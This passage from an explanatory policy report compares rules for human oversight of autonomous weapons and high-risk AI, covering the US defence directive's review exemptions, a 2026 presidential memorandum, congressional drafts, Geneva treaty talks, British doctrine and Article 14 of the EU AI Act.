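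The directive's categories are more precise. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which corresponds to approval. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general type, such as every tank of one model. If an operator approved 20 drones in four groups, as in the earlier example, the weapon would probably still count as semi-autonomous.

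An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon corresponds to oversight by veto. It can select and engage targets by itself, but the operator must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition sets no minimum time for the operator to intervene. An operator has no time to stop a tank's defence system from firing at a rocket 150 metres away, but could stop it from firing again after a mistake. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage is unacceptable, which the directive doesn't specify.

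Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how an army uses it. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. That procedure makes the drone semi-autonomous, but a change in procedure alone could make it autonomous.

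### Which weapons escape senior review

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The Department of Defense's directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. The exemptions were narrower in 2012 than in 2023, as the table shows for some typical cases.

| Weapon | Senior review under the 2012 edition? | Senior review under the 2023 edition? |
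| --- | --- | --- |
| Interceptor drone that attacks only the track an operator selects | No | No |
| Crewed ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless vetoed | No | No |
| Gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones unless vetoed | Yes | No |
| Sentry gun that fires at people unless vetoed | Yes | Yes |
| Missile battery that no operator can override | Yes | Yes |
| Jammer that chooses which drones to jam by itself | No | No |

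The two editions treat human targets in nearly the same way. The 2012 exemption for supervised defences excluded "selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 exemption covers only "materiel targets". Neither edition bans weapons that select people, and both refer such weapons to the senior officials. Campaigners for a ban are therefore seeking something American policy has never contained.

The larger change is that the exemption now also covers defences for remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. The 2012 exemption covered only "manned" installations and platforms. The 2023 edition also confirms that a networked weapon can be located away from the base it protects.

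For crewed ships and bases, the weapon must be meant to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". The paragraph on uncrewed vehicles has no such condition. A supervised gun could therefore be exempt from the review even if it protects an empty boat from a slow drone that an operator has several minutes to assess. The exemption should be narrower for uncrewed vehicles than for crewed ships. Losing an empty boat costs money, but shooting down a friendly aircraft can kill people, so the case for a careful human check is stronger than it is for a ship with 300 people aboard.

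Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and trained operators, and they still have to allow appropriate human judgement. Under the directive's definition of failure, minimising unintended engagements means reducing them to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon that avoided them by never firing would not meet the requirement.

In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The 2012 edition explicitly excluded legal reviews from this waiver. The 2023 edition dropped that wording, but another paragraph still requires legal reviews for all these weapons, so the practical difference may be small.

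### The White House order

The directive is a departmental policy, so a president can have it rewritten without asking Congress. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to issue an update within 90 days and to review it every year. That deadline passed by the end of September, but no new edition appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 rules seem to remain in force.

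The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It calls for AI that is reliable and "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human veto would meet that definition, and a commander who watches results and changes the limits might meet it too. The memorandum does not require a person to approve each shot.

It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. That is sensible for a battery under attack, which a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off. But the rule also makes the government more clearly responsible for a fault that emerges later, because the maker can no longer fix it without approval. Nguyen and Horowitz discuss a policy that leaves accountability with the military chain of command instead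 of outside regulators in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

In November 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth added pressure to approve counter-drone requests faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The order concerns permission to buy and use equipment, not the decision to fire. Recording the harm delay can cause is a good idea, because a base without defences may lose people too. But if officials have to report every delay and nobody has to report a narrowly avoided mistake, they will see the evidence for moving faster and very little of the evidence for caution.

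### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define human judgement more precisely in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on June 10, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added technical requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon would have to include a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic it used to select targets.

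These records would help settle who was at fault. In a case like the *Gettysburg*'s, they could show whether the computer displayed a wrong label or the crew misread a correct one.

The committee also wanted a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which accident statistics leave out. It would work only if crews reported honestly, which they are more likely to do if a report doesn't lead to punishment. The committee gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds, a cut that would make the new duties hard to carry out.

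The draft would have written the directive's senior review into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. It also required designs that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, attribute a provision with that aim to Senator Mark Kelly. The phrase states a useful principle, but the ability to intervene and the records are more likely to change how a weapon works.

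Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House's draft called for guidelines on AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, including software that only gives advice. The experiments on automation bias support this approach.

On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had compiled from the two versions. The section headings in the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) suggest that none of the sections on procurement or research contains the Senate's safeguards for autonomous weapons. The negotiators may not have dropped the safeguards, because some could be in a later part of the bill. Any that remained weren't yet law, because the bill still needed votes in both houses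 and the president's signature.

Section 113 of the bill, which deals directly with protection missions, concerns standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic" defences against small drones. "Kinetic" means that they physically hit the target instead of jamming it. An earlier House version, as described by the House Armed Services Committee, would have the secretary of the Army write those standards. The standards could usefully specify how many urgent decisions one operator may face at once, or how a battery should behave when it loses its link. If they covered only whether the sensors and launchers can exchange data, each unit would have to decide those matters itself.

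### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. They make decisions by consensus, so in practice any one country can block one.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The mandate at the November 2026 conference was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This is a step forward because elaborating an instrument means drafting it, while a set of elements can remain a list of ideas. But "instrument" can mean either a binding treaty or an unenforceable political declaration, and any member opposed to the result can block it because consensus is required.

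Many countries had wanted to go further before the conference met. In September 2025, 42 of them said the experts' draft was a good enough basis to begin negotiations. Later that year, more than 150 countries backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Russia has long argued that existing law is sufficient. The United States has preferred national rules and voluntary commitments to a new treaty.

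The United Nations had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, and Tan attributes the failure partly to disagreement over what such a weapon is. The definition matters greatly for air defence. One that covers every machine able to select and engage a target would include Aegis in Auto-Special and most ships' last-resort guns, and the countries that own them would insist on exceptions. A narrower definition, limited to machines that nobody can override, would exclude most existing defences and also a sentry gun that fires at people unless an operator objects.

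A group of willing countries could write a treaty outside the convention, as happened with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. It could be stricter than one agreed within the convention, since no opponent would have a veto. However, the countries with the largest arsenals would probably stay out, as the United States, Russia and China did with both of those treaties. Campaigners argue that a treaty can still make a weapon disreputable among countries that haven't signed it. That is more likely to work against autonomous weapons that target people than against missile defences, because few governments would be ashamed to own missile defences.

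### Britain's approach

Britain has said more firmly than the United States that it doesn't want fully autonomous weapons, but it defines "autonomous" narrowly. In military doctrine published in 2017, it reserved the word for machines that could understand higher-level intent and direction. By that standard, a gun that detects and shoots down missiles by itself is merely automated. Britain could therefore promise not to build autonomous weapons while operating weapons that the Pentagon defines as autonomous.

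In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can provide that involvement through live supervision or by setting the weapon's operating limits beforehand. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined, partly because it thought a definition might soon be out of date.

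British and American policies are more similar than their wording suggests. Both allow human control to be exercised before the mission and leave the amount to case-by-case judgment. The main difference is that the American directive sets out a procedure, with named officials and listed exemptions, so outsiders can at least argue about whether a weapon should have gone through it.

### Article 14 and civil missions

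The European Union's AI Act is more specific about supervision, but it doesn't cover armed forces. Article 14 requires makers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk uses include some systems for running critical infrastructure, dispatching ambulances and fire engines, policing, and controlling borders. A mine-clearing or rescue robot isn't high-risk merely because it moves by itself.

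Under the article, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is working abnormally;
- stay aware of the danger of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The amount of oversight must match the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. The law also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is better than only requiring a human in the loop, because assigning someone with no authority to stop the system wouldn't satisfy it. The law also mentions automation bias, which is unusual. But making people aware of the bias is less effective than training them with a machine that sometimes fails, so a maker that only adds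 a paragraph to the manual probably does little to reduce it.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It requires a second person in no other situation. Governments may drop the two-person check in policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate. This exception removes much of the protection, because a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest in those fields.

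EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, Article 14 is a guide to what makers will have to do. Once the rules apply, a maker that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From December 9, 2026, a separate EU law on defective products will treat software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. European makers of civil machines will therefore be much easier to hold responsible than American makers of weapons.

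The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. A camera tower that an army uses only to guard its own base is therefore exempt, but the Act may apply in full if the police use the same tower and software to identify people at a border. If the army lent its tower to the police, even for a weekend, the tower would come under the civil rules, and someone would have to check beforehand that it met them.
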